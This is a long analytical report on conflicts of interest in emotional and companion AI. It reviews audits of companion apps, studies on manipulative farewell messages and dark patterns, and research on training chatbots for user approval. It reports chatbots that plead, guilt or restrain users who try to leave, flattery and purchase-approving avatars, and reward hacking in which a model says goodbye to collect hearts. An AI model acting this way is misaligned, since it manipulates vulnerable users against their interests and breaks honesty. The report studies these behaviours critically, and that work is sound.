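# Conflicts of interest when wellness companies define safe behaviour for emotional AI

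## What is the conflict of interest in emotional AI?

Emotional AI is a loose name for chatbots that people use for comfort, companionship or help with distress, whether or not the maker intended that use. The companies that sell these chatbots also create many of the tests, guidelines and advisory arrangements used to define safe emotional support. This is a conflict of interest because they earn money from the products they help set the standards for. Whether the money distorts those standards is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the kind of product and how the company charges for it.

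### The products and their users

The market has four kinds of product. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT help with many kinds of task, and many people also talk to them about their troubles. Companion apps such as Replika offer an ongoing simulated relationship. Wellness apps such as Wysa offer help with coping and emotional support but do not claim to treat an illness. Regulated clinical tools do claim to treat an illness, and in the United States their makers answer to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that reviews drugs and medical devices. *Wellness Applications*, a testing guide from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), uses the same four categories.

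Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Governing Mental Health AI* (2026), a summary of a workshop with researchers, clinicians and developers, reports no broad consensus on where a wellness feature ends and a clinical function begins. It lists Wysa under wellness apps but puts Ash, a rival made by Slingshot AI, under a separate heading for language models developed specifically for mental health.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* of 20 November 2026 that the FDA had authorised no chatbots for mental health care. The agency has cleared narrower products. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status tracker on an app vendor's site, gives the example of Motivista, a prescription program for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as withdrawal and flattened emotion. Motivista is not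 a conversational AI. The nearest thing to a regulated chatbot is Unpacked, a voice agent from the company Limbic that gives 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy by phone, overseen by clinicians. The FDA has accepted Unpacked into a pilot scheme but has not cleared it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*.

According to GAO, nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), a nationally representative survey, similarly found 19.2%, or roughly 8.2 million people, up from 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. The survey did not separate therapy chatbots from general-purpose ones, as Advisory Board's *AMA sounds the alarm over youths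 turning to AI* (2026) points out, so it cannot show how much of this use involves products whose makers planned for it.

Figures for adults vary more. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* (2026) gives 22%. OPEN MINDS's *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports 53.6%, from a George Mason University survey of 507 adults in December 2025. But that survey asked about managing stress, anxiety or other mental health needs, which is much broader than asking for advice. The share of US adults is probably at least a fifth, but any higher estimate depends heavily on how the question is worded.

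Powers Health's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 92% of young users who had sought advice from a chatbot called it somewhat or very helpful. The researchers warned that this may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter rather than the quality of the guidance. The general public is less positive. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 39% said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said they do more to help, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026). Neither result measures harm or benefit, but the first shows why a company cannot establish either by asking its customers whether they feel better.

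### Support and sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Agreement is often deserved, so only the excess counts as sycophancy.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her sister forgot her birthday, and that she is finished with her sister and will block her number tonight. A supportive reply might be, "That hurts, and I can see why you feel overlooked. Has she let you down like this before, or is tonight the first time? You can still block her tomorrow." A sycophantic reply might be, "You're right to cut her off. Someone who loved you would never forget. You deserve people who show up, and I'm always here." Both replies are warm, and the woman may well prefer the second. The supportive reply accepts her feeling without endorsing her decision to cut off her sister. The sycophantic reply also endorses the decision,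 based on one missed birthday and one side of the story, and offers the chatbot as a substitute for her sister.

Validation is part of good care. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, a collection of expert answers, Arthur Kleinman counts acknowledgement, affirmation and empathic response among the established principles of ethical care, and asks whether they should also be central to a patient's experience of AI. A person who expects a lecture will stop talking, and then nobody can help. But care also involves challenge. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which many wellness apps draw on, works in large part by having patients test their beliefs against the evidence. For people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, steady reassurance can be harmful. Stanford HAI's summary warns that validation-seeking and prolonged engagement can reinforce compulsive patterns.

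So the right mixture depends on the person and the moment. If the sister in the example had been cruel for twenty years, "you can still block her tomorrow" would be poor advice, and simply agreeing might be kind. More generally, Daniel Barron argues in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection that safety has meaning only in relation to a specific task and what counts as failing at it. An appointment scheduler and a chatbot for lonely people fail in different ways. Someone therefore has to decide what an emotional chatbot's task is, how much agreement is too much, and over how many conversations to look for harm.

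At present the companies make most of these decisions. GAO says there is no universal off switch for sycophancy. Users can change some settings, but developers control the larger adjustments, which are made through the system prompt (a company's standing instructions to its model) and the reward signals (the scores used in training to make some replies likelier than others). The companies also have the evidence. Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, writes that much of what is known about these interactions comes from short-term studies or company disclosures. Stanford HAI adds that most existing measures reflect developers' technical priorities, such as the percentage of messages with possible signs of an emergency, rather than the goals of mental health care. It also says nobody currently knows how often sycophancy happens, to whom, and with what effect.

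### What makes it a conflict of interest

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (Thompson, 1993), an article for doctors and medical researchers by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson. It describes conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare, "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest", such as financial gain. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick, 2003) quotes the definition in full. In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine adapted it to "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" of undue influence on judgement or actions, in the chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (National Academies, 2009).

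Because the committee defines a conflict of interest as a risk, a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest has actually influenced anyone. Saying that a company has a conflict describes its situation and implies nothing about the honesty of the people who work there. Profit is a legitimate secondary interest, within limits, and becomes objectionable only when it outweighs the primary interest in a decision.

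The committee gave several reasons against judging a company's decisions without looking at its finances, as the company might ask critics to do. Outsiders can rarely establish motives, especially those of institutions. The people affected usually cannot judge a decision, and those who can may find out only after the harm is done. Many decisions also have decent reasons on each side, and research the committee cites suggests that people can be influenced without noticing. These last two reasons apply to sycophancy. Almost any single choice between comforting a user and questioning them is defensible, so a small, steady bias towards the profitable answer would not make any one decision look wrong.

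The committee distinguishes conflicts of interest from what it calls conflicts of obligation, in which two primary duties conflict. A therapist who must choose between soothing a patient and confronting them faces a conflict of obligation, even if no money is involved. Chatbot developers face the same dilemma, which becomes a conflict of interest when one option is also more profitable.

The concept of a conflict of interest applies to a company that tells users, employers or legislators what safe emotional support is, because they rely on its judgement and the definition addresses that role. The concept fits less well when a company only sells an app. Thompson and the committee wrote about professionals, who owe patients a recognised duty, whereas a software company owes its customers less. Nobody says that a shoe manufacturer has a conflict of interest because it wants to sell shoes. For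 a company that only sells an app, "incentive" may be the better word.

### Three conflicts, and who pays

Three separate conflicts tend to run together in discussions of emotional AI.

A company has a *revenue conflict* when it earns more if people use its product more or keep using it for longer. People like being agreed with, so the company has a reason to set a high limit on how much its AI can agree with users.

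The *rivalry conflict* arises when a company writes a standard that buyers will use to compare its product with others. It doesn't require cheating. A firm that employs human therapists will naturally think that referral to a human deserves a lot of weight in a safety score, while a firm without therapists will emphasise other criteria. Spring Health, which sells mental health care through employers and led the development of the chatbot safety test VERA-MH, is in this position.

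The *liability conflict* arises when a definition of safety also limits what a company can be sued for, or keeps its product outside medical regulation. If "safe" means showing a crisis line whenever a user mentions suicide, a company can comply and prove it. This definition leaves out slower harms, such as a user's growing dependence on the chatbot.

These conflicts can push in different directions. The revenue conflict encourages more agreement and more conversation. Fear of liability can encourage a chatbot that switches to a script at the first sign of distress, which is a failure of care but hardly sycophancy. The claim that commercial incentives weaken resistance to sycophancy is therefore mainly about the revenue conflict. The other two conflicts affect whether anyone's test would detect the weakening.

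How a company charges determines which conflict weighs most. The revenue conflict is clearest with advertising, because every extra minute of use is another chance to show an advertisement. It is more ambiguous with a flat subscription, which brings in the same sum however many messages a user sends, while each reply adds to the company's computing bill. The company's commercial interest is therefore in retention, the share of users who come back and renew. People may renew because the product helps them or because they have come to depend on it, and the company's accounts don't show which. A user who recovers and leaves is a clinical success, but the company loses a subscriber. Companies that serve the public directly, whether funded by subscriptions or advertising, also face the liability conflict, with no clinician or employer standing between them and an injured user.

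Under employer contracts, the employer pays for the product and its staff use it. A fixed price per employee gives the vendor no reward for long conversations, but the revenue conflict returns if the employer looks at usage figures when deciding whether to renew. The rivalry conflict is stronger here than elsewhere because an employer choosing for thousands of staff cannot judge the product from personal use and will want a score or badge to go by. Employers also want protection if something goes wrong, which adds to the liability conflict.

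Stanford HAI's summary calls business models built to maximise engagement "structurally at odds" with healthy use. It supports this mostly by analogy with social media, where courts have linked the drive to keep people on a platform to addiction and harm to minors. The analogy is a reason to expect the same of chatbots, but not direct evidence of it. The conflict is also not inevitable. MedTech Dive reports that Limbic and SonderMind will be able to offer their tools under a Medicare model that pays providers for improving patients' outcomes. This ties revenue much more closely to patients' interests, though it also gives vendors a stake in how Medicare measures recovery.

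### The room that "general wellness" leaves

US law excludes software from the definition of a medical device if its purpose is to maintain or encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued on 6 January, shows how much depends on the claims a company makes. A product can stay outside device review if its maker promises that it helps people "manage stress", but not if its maker says it helps treat an anxiety disorder. The guidance also accepts some claims that mention a disorder, such as that software that tracks sleep, work and exercise "may help living well with anxiety". Two chatbots could therefore hold much the same conversations, yet only one might be subject to device review.

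A wellness product must also be low risk, but the guidance explains risk mainly in physical terms. Its examples of products that are not low risk are sunlamps, implants, lasers, a neurostimulator and a device that draws blood. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that the update does not specifically address AI products. The guidance gives companies no threshold for excessive agreement and no test for dependence. The FDA also states that a product's inclusion in the category does not establish that it is safe or effective. The company therefore largely decides what "safe" means for a wellness chatbot. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for the agency's advisers, says that most commercially available mental health technologies are consumer wellness apps that the FDA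 does not review, and that users may not know the difference.

Companies have good reason to stay in the general wellness category. *FDA Updates Its General Wellness Device Framework* (2026), from the law firm Loeb & Loeb, advises that going straight to market can significantly affect strategy, cost and launch date. Alison Darcy, the founder of the therapy chatbot Woebot, describes the alternative in the American Academy collection. Woebot had a safety committee with an outside physician as chair, a doctoral-level head of monitoring, and support staff that included a biostatistician. Darcy reports no serious adverse events among more than 1.5 million users, and concludes that when doing the right thing is prohibitively expensive and slow, people may feel encouraged to act as if they were unregulated. Darcy had a company to defend, but her argument is a reason to doubt that more oversight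 always makes products safer.

The line between wellness products and medical devices may discourage some kinds of candour. Under the FDA's 2026 guidance, a wellness product may suggest that a user see a professional, provided it does not name a specific condition or call a reading abnormal. The FDA wrote that passage with wearable sensors in mind, and it is unclear how far it applies to chatbots. If the agency did apply it to them, an app that told a user "this sounds like depression, please see a doctor" would look more like a medical device than one that kept sympathising.

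## What do companion and wellness apps do to keep people talking?

Companion apps make money by showing advertisements around conversations, selling virtual currency to spend during conversations, and charging subscriptions for better conversations. The most detailed account of how this works is *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), a Trinity College Dublin audit of five popular apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi.

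### How a conversation becomes revenue

HiWaifu, whose characters are mostly anime figures, plays a full-screen video ad every time a user opens a chat, so the company can earn money from each visit even if the user never pays.

All five apps also have an in-app currency, which users can spend on items for their character or on extra AI-generated content. The currency obscures how much real money users have spent. It also tends to leave them with a small balance, which gives them a reason to come back. People will only buy things for a character they care about, so this income depends on users' attachment to the character as well as how often they visit.

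Subscription income, as the previous section explained, depends on renewals more than on long sessions.

Companion apps earn little per user. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), a review from Harvard Business School, gives 28 million active users for Character.AI, 4 million for Chai and 2.5 million for Replika. Rauh and colleagues cite a TechCrunch report that companion apps were on track to take in $120 million in 2025. Even if those three apps had taken in all of it, they would have earned less than $4 per user that year. Most users probably pay little or nothing, so a company needs to keep many people using its app long enough for some of them to start paying.

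Companion apps lose many of their users over time, even though their sessions can be as long as those of games. It therefore matters commercially what happens when a user tries to leave.

### What happens when a user says goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied the moment when a user leaves a conversation. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots by searching old conversations for 60 common farewells. They found farewells in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness app. The rate passed 50% in the longest conversations. An app can therefore often detect that a user is about to leave, and respond.

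The researchers then collected 200 replies to a goodbye from each of six apps, 1,200 in all. No human users took part, although the abstract calls these "real farewells". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, and then the researchers' script sent a stock line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the authors read the companion's reply and judged whether it was emotionally manipulative.

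By the paper's count, PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies in 59% of cases, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5%, Chai in 13.5% and Flourish in none. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the five apps other than Flourish; including Flourish lowers it to 31%. The figure of "nearly half" in the closing discussion doesn't match the paper's own counts.

The audit cannot show that anyone designed the replies, so these rates are not necessarily a measure of company policy. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, which host characters written by users, the researchers picked popular characters at random. Some users may want a possessive boyfriend who objects when they leave. The replies could also come from fiction in a model's training data, or from training that rewarded longer conversations. The rates do not follow the business model closely either. PolyBuzz, Talkie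 and Chai all carried advertisements, and they had the two highest rates and the lowest of the five.

Flourish, a "24/7 Wellness Buddy" designed around mental health, is the exception. It operates as a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purpose includes a public good as well as profit, and it was the only one of the six apps that sold no premium add-ons. The researchers predicted that it would not manipulate users, and it didn't, which shows that a companion app can let people go. But one app isn't enough to tell whether its purpose, its corporate form or its lack of add-ons explains the result. Neither this audit nor the Dublin one covered Wysa or Ash, so Flourish is the only evidence in either about wellness apps.

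De Freitas and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments (they published their analysis plans in advance) to test whether manipulative replies work. In the first, 1,161 paid participants chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and then sent a goodbye. Jessie replied with a randomly assigned message, either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye exchange on a fictional app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it.

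| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Further messages sent | Intent to quit the app (out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain farewell | n/a | 0.23 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out: there is "one more thing" to say | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint: the character grabs the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond: the character demands an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
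| Premature exit: the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect: the character needs the user | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested |

(The audit shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics.)

All five messages kept people longer than a plain farewell did. The "up to 14×" in the paper's abstract refers to the hint of one more thing, which raised the average number of further messages from 0.23 to 3.60 and kept people about 82 seconds longer. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a message promising more information almost requires the reply "what is it?" In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it does not depend on a long relationship.

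Curiosity explained part of the effect of the hint, and anger explained part of the increase in messages under all five tactics. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. The researchers also read 250 conversations that participants had continued, and in 75% of them the person said again that they were leaving. Many were just being polite. A company that looked only at its usage figures would have counted all these messages as engagement.

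The tactics can also hurt the company. Restraint and emotional neglect sharply raised people's intention to quit the app and criticise it to others. Both also raised ratings of the company's legal liability from 58 to 76 out of 100. But the hint of one more thing, which kept people talking longest, did not significantly worsen any of these measures. Fear of a backlash might therefore lead a company to drop the crude tactics and keep the subtle one. De Freitas has more or less suggested this. According to The Star's *Harvard researchers just documented how AI emotionally manipulates people* (2025), he advised apps that depend on engagement to reconsider these tactics, or at least to consider "maybe only using some of them rather than others". But the subtle tactic may weaken as people learn to recognise it. In a talk also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026)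 added that curiosity has less effect on people who see a manipulative intent.

These experiments measured one session with an unfamiliar chatbot and stated intentions about a fictional app, but not whether anyone came back the next day, which is what a subscription business cares about. Restraint and neglect made up about a third of the manipulative replies in the audit, even though these results suggest such replies should drive customers away. Either the companies had not optimised their apps' replies to goodbyes very carefully, or people attached to a companion react differently from paid participants.

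De Freitas's 2026 review proposes that a companion which acts hurt appeals to the user's wish to give care as well as receive it, so leaving feels like abandoning someone. The first experiment found no sign that guilt kept people talking, but participants spent only fifteen minutes with an unfamiliar companion, which is a poor test of whether it does. The review predicts a stronger effect in users who are already attached.

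A chatbot that pleads with a user to stay is resisting what the user has just said they want, which is, if anything, the opposite of sycophancy. But a chatbot that always agrees can build the attachment that such pleas exploit, since the review lists reliable validation among the features that make people attach to companions so strongly. The farewell study is good evidence that popular apps produce replies that serve the company at the user's expense, but only indirect evidence about sycophancy.

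### Levels, coins and subscription screens

The Dublin audit looked at the apps' screens and menus more than at their conversations. Rauh and colleagues listed over 130 companion apps and chose the five with the most users among those built around a customisable simulated relationship. Replika is the only app in both audits.

A researcher followed a script through each app in three stages. In the first, they created an account and a character. In the second, they explored everything available without paying, including settings, shops and mini-games. In the third, they bought some in-app currency and a subscription, tried the paid features and then cancelled. As part of the script, they also left the app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications arrived. Two researchers independently marked up recordings of the second and third stages for each app, then compared notes.

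They looked mainly for dark patterns, which they define as interfaces that manipulate choices or information to benefit the designer at the user's expense, whether or not anyone intended it. They found 87 that involved information, such as claims that a character has "infinite" memory, and 100 that involved the way an app presents choices. Over half of those 100 gave one option more prominence than another, typically with a large "subscribe" button and a small "X" to decline. Another 89 fitted neither category, and many of these were pop-up advertisements.

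I don't put much weight on the totals. An app with more screens has more places for dark patterns to appear, and the researchers disagreed about when ordinary marketing becomes manipulation, most often in the last group. They also saw only what a new user would have seen in November 2025. A grant from the UK's AI Security Institute funded the work, so no company in the market was involved.

Some companion apps turn the user's relationship with a character into a reason to return or pay. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users coins for their first visit of each day. Linky puts this reward on its subscription screen, so users who collect it are likely to see the prices. All three apps also score the user's relationship with a character, and higher levels unlock features, including more "intimacy". Paradot tells users that the character is forming memories, then offers them an upgrade when they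 tap to see those memories.

Replika shows the companion's avatar behind its subscription screens, and the avatar expresses pleasure when the user buys something for it. This is much closer to sycophancy than the farewells are, because a character that the user may regard as a friend or partner approves of the purchase whether or not it was a good idea.

The researchers also told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character begged them not to go, and Replika's and Linky's characters asked them to explain themselves. HiWaifu's character tried to make them feel a little guilty, but the message then described the character walking away. Paradot sent a picture of the character with a blank expression. These are single messages, but those from Nomi, Replika and Linky resemble what De Freitas and colleagues found in a larger sample.

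Replika's app-store listing says the product can improve mental well-being. Rauh and colleagues argue that levels and rewards contradict such claims. That goes a bit far, since a language-learning app can use daily rewards and still teach French. Neither audit measured whether the extra use does people any good.

### Does more time bring more benefit?

The best-known attempt to answer this question is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), a randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

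After adjusting for scores at the start, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day finished the month lonelier, socialised less with other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. But the researchers did not assign the amount of time, so a participant whose month was going badly may have talked more. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. Most people used it lightly, for an average of 5.3 minutes a day.

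People randomly assigned to the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for those assigned to text. After adjusting for time spent, the voice group was slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text group, though this advantage faded among heavier users. The adjustment weakens the comparison, because the voice itself affected how long people talked. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that a design which increases use must be harmful.

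OpenAI helped conduct this research on its own product, and four of the trial's eleven authors worked there. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), was written primarily by OpenAI staff and used software to classify over 3 million ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading them. It found that very heavy use was associated with more signs of dependence, and that a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of emotional conversations. OpenAI was willing to publish these unfavourable findings, but outsiders could not have done the analysis without the company because it holds the conversations.

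In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Stanford, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen, using software that blocked access. Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the fourteen-day group, and those participants reported seeing more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the break ended, among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

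This is much stronger evidence of causation than the OpenAI and MIT trial provides, although the effect is small and participants knew which group they were in. Mood and broader well-being did not change significantly, and the benefit did not depend on how much time people had been spending with ChatGPT each day. Because 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, the study provides little evidence about people who use a chatbot for comfort. Some participants said that without ChatGPT they had asked friends and colleagues for help.

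In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a more relevant group, Character.AI users, but did not run an experiment. They surveyed 1,182 people and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still use them intensively, and this continued use was associated with slightly lower well-being. Less in-person time with other people accounted for most of the association. But the second survey measured use, social contact and well-being at the same time, so people may have turned to Character.AI because they were already seeing less of their friends.

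Together, these studies don't support the idea that more time brings more benefit. If anything, they suggest a small harm, at least to people's social lives, but the evidence is weakest for companion apps, where companies have the clearest incentive to prolong use.

### The case that people return because it helps

A company can reply that retention shows its app is succeeding, since people also go back to a good café or a good therapist. On this view, the heavy users in these studies were already lonely before they used the apps, and have found something that helps.

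There is decent evidence that AI companions can help users in some ways. De Freitas's review describes experiments, some of them his own, in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and better than watching YouTube. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 3% volunteered that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. In a six-week trial of a wellness-oriented companion, which De Freitas co-wrote, students assigned to use it had better well-being than those who were not. Other results in the review are less favourable. Texting daily with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, and a 21-day trial with 183 people found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships.

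The relief from loneliness returned with each day's session but did not build up over a week, which may be the most important detail. People will keep returning to a product that makes them feel better for an evening but leaves them just as lonely the next day, and they will truthfully say that it helps. So even when a product has real benefits, the company's interests may still differ from the user's.

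A company could run an experiment to find out why people return to its app. It could switch off the messages that plead with users not to leave, the daily coins and the relationship levels for a random half of its users, then track return visits and survey well-being in both halves for several months. If people return because the product helps them, the half without these features should return almost as often. If fewer of them return and they feel no worse, the features were keeping people who had little to gain by staying.

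Limiting daily use for randomly chosen users would also help, because it would remove the main weakness of the OpenAI and MIT trial. Some school apps already limit daily use for everyone. People who quit are a third source of evidence. If a companion works by helping people through a difficult period, many of those who quit should be doing well and seeing more of their friends. If they leave angry or broke, or move straight to a rival app, the café comparison looks much weaker. Zhang and colleagues' follow-up sample included 108 people who had stopped using Character.AI, and the company could contact far more.

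The first of these experiments is an ordinary A/B test, except that users are also asked how they are. In an A/B test, a company gives different users different versions of a product and compares what they do.

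## How can training on user approval make a chatbot agree too much?

Daily coins and pleading farewells influence when users start and end a conversation, but training shapes every reply. If a company rewards the replies that people like, it can train a chatbot to flatter them without anyone asking for flattery, because people often like being agreed with.

### How a reply earns a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how developers train a chatbot. They start with a model that can already predict text and train it on examples of ideal replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies to a prompt and software scores each reply on a set of reward signals. These signals may cover whether the reply is correct, safe and liked by users. A training algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely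 and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle repeats over many prompts.

People can't score every reply, so many of the scores come from a reward model, a second model that predicts human judgements. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid raters compare replies and pick the better one. Companies can also use feedback from their customers, such as thumbs-up clicks. Williams, Carroll and colleagues point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that this feedback is free and fits companies' commercial interests.

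Suppose there are only two scores, one for quality (Q) and one for approval (A). The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

R = (1 − w) × Q + w × A

Here R is the reward and w, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the reward that depends on approval.

Suppose a widower tells a chatbot that he has stopped going to his grief support group because everyone there finds him tiresome. A validating reply might be, "You're better off without people who make you feel that way." A challenging reply might be, "That sounds lonely. Did somebody say something, or was it a feeling you had?" The scores below are invented and range from 0 to 10.

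| Reply | Quality | Approval | Reward at w = 0.3 | Reward at w = 0.4 | Reward at w = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Validating | 6 | 9 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| Challenging | 8 | 6 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.0 |

The challenging reply scores 2 points higher than the validating reply on quality and 3 points lower on approval. If w is the weight on approval, the two replies earn equal rewards when 2 × (1 − w) = 3 × w, which gives w = 0.4. Training favours the challenging reply below that weight and the validating reply above it. In general, the weight at which the preference changes is the quality gap divided by the sum of the quality and approval gaps.

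The weight at which the preference flips therefore depends on the user. If the widower were more upset and gave the challenging reply only 3 for approval, the approval gap would be 6 and the preference would flip at w = 0.25. The same weight could be harmless when people ask about spreadsheets but favour validation when they are in distress.

A company can also cross the flipping point by accident. Suppose quality has a weight of 2 and approval a weight of 1, so that w is one third. If engineers add a second signal that tracks approval, also with a weight of 1, w rises to one half. Quality now has less influence on the result, even though nobody reduced its weight.

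How much the model's behaviour changes depends on how strongly training favours replies with higher reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of RLHF that multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(βR), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here R is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the preference for reward. If the original model would give the widower the validating reply 30% of the time and the challenging one 70%, then at w = 0.5 and β = 2 the validating share rises to about 54%. At β = 6 it reaches about 90%, although the validating reply's reward is still only half a point higher.

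Shapira and colleagues prove that when training optimizes lightly for reward, sycophancy increases if replies that agree with a user's false claim earn more reward on average than replies that correct it. Under stronger optimization, the average can be a poor guide because a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high rewards may dominate. Training amplifies an existing tendency, so a model that almost never agrees with a given falsehood will change little. In their experiments, reward gaps favouring agreement were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration tested.

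They define sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief, which is narrower than the definition used here. Their definition applies to the widower only if someone knows what the group really thinks of him. Their analysis also shows why setting w to zero would not fully solve the problem, since the "quality" score already contains some approval if the paid raters favour agreement.

### Two companies that trained on their users

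In 2023, Chai Research, which makes the companion app Chai, openly described training for engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started from GPT-J, an open model, and trained it further on novels because ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They built reward models from records of what users did after each reply. One predicted whether the user would keep talking, another predicted whether the user would keep the reply rather than press a button for a new one, and a third combined the two.

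The chatbot generated several candidate replies to each message, normally four, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score. The researchers didn't retrain the chatbot on these scores. Over thirty days, they compared the three versions with a chatbot whose replies weren't scored, using separate groups of new users.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
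| --- | --- | --- |
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The paper's largest gain in conversation length was 70%. All these figures are relative to the unscored chatbot, so a 30% gain in retention could mean a rise from 10% of users to 13%. The paper is also rough in places, with "X%" where a result should be. But these were live tests on real customers, and they show that a fairly crude score, applied to a small model, could bring more people back a month later.

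The version that lengthened conversations most improved retention least, so long sessions might be the wrong target for a subscription business. The researchers didn't measure sycophancy or well-being, and assumed that people who stay and return are enjoying themselves. In a later audit, De Freitas and colleagues found that Chai had a comparatively low rate of manipulative farewells, which suggests that past training for engagement doesn't predict every kind of bad behaviour.

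Meta ran a test much closer to the formula above. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta AI, a general-purpose chatbot, would put a heart on a reply. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were likelier to be active in their second week. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, which makes it 0%, 9% or 23% of the total. (Each score had its own set of prompts, so the weighted sum only approximates what the researchers did.)

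In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one. The helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16% respectively, and the safety score also fell. According to the paper's introduction, the gain in hearts came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in helpfulness. The gain was small in absolute terms. Users put hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, so a 28% increase means roughly 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages.

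The biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, the uses most relevant to emotional AI. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, and it sometimes penalized appropriate refusals. Its main effect was to make the tone more cheerful. The study shows that rewarding approval can reduce quality somewhat, but Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, so it does not show that the decline took the form of excessive agreement.

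The trained chatbots also started saying goodbye too often. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant chat, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% in the version with the highest weight. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model finds an easy way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. A company that wants long conversations would not want this result, so approval and engagement are clearly different targets. Asking fewer questions may not be good for users either, since the challenging reply to the widower is mostly a question.

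### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Neither company reported what its training did to vulnerable users. Williams and colleagues studied this with simulated users because repeatedly retraining a chatbot on real users would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

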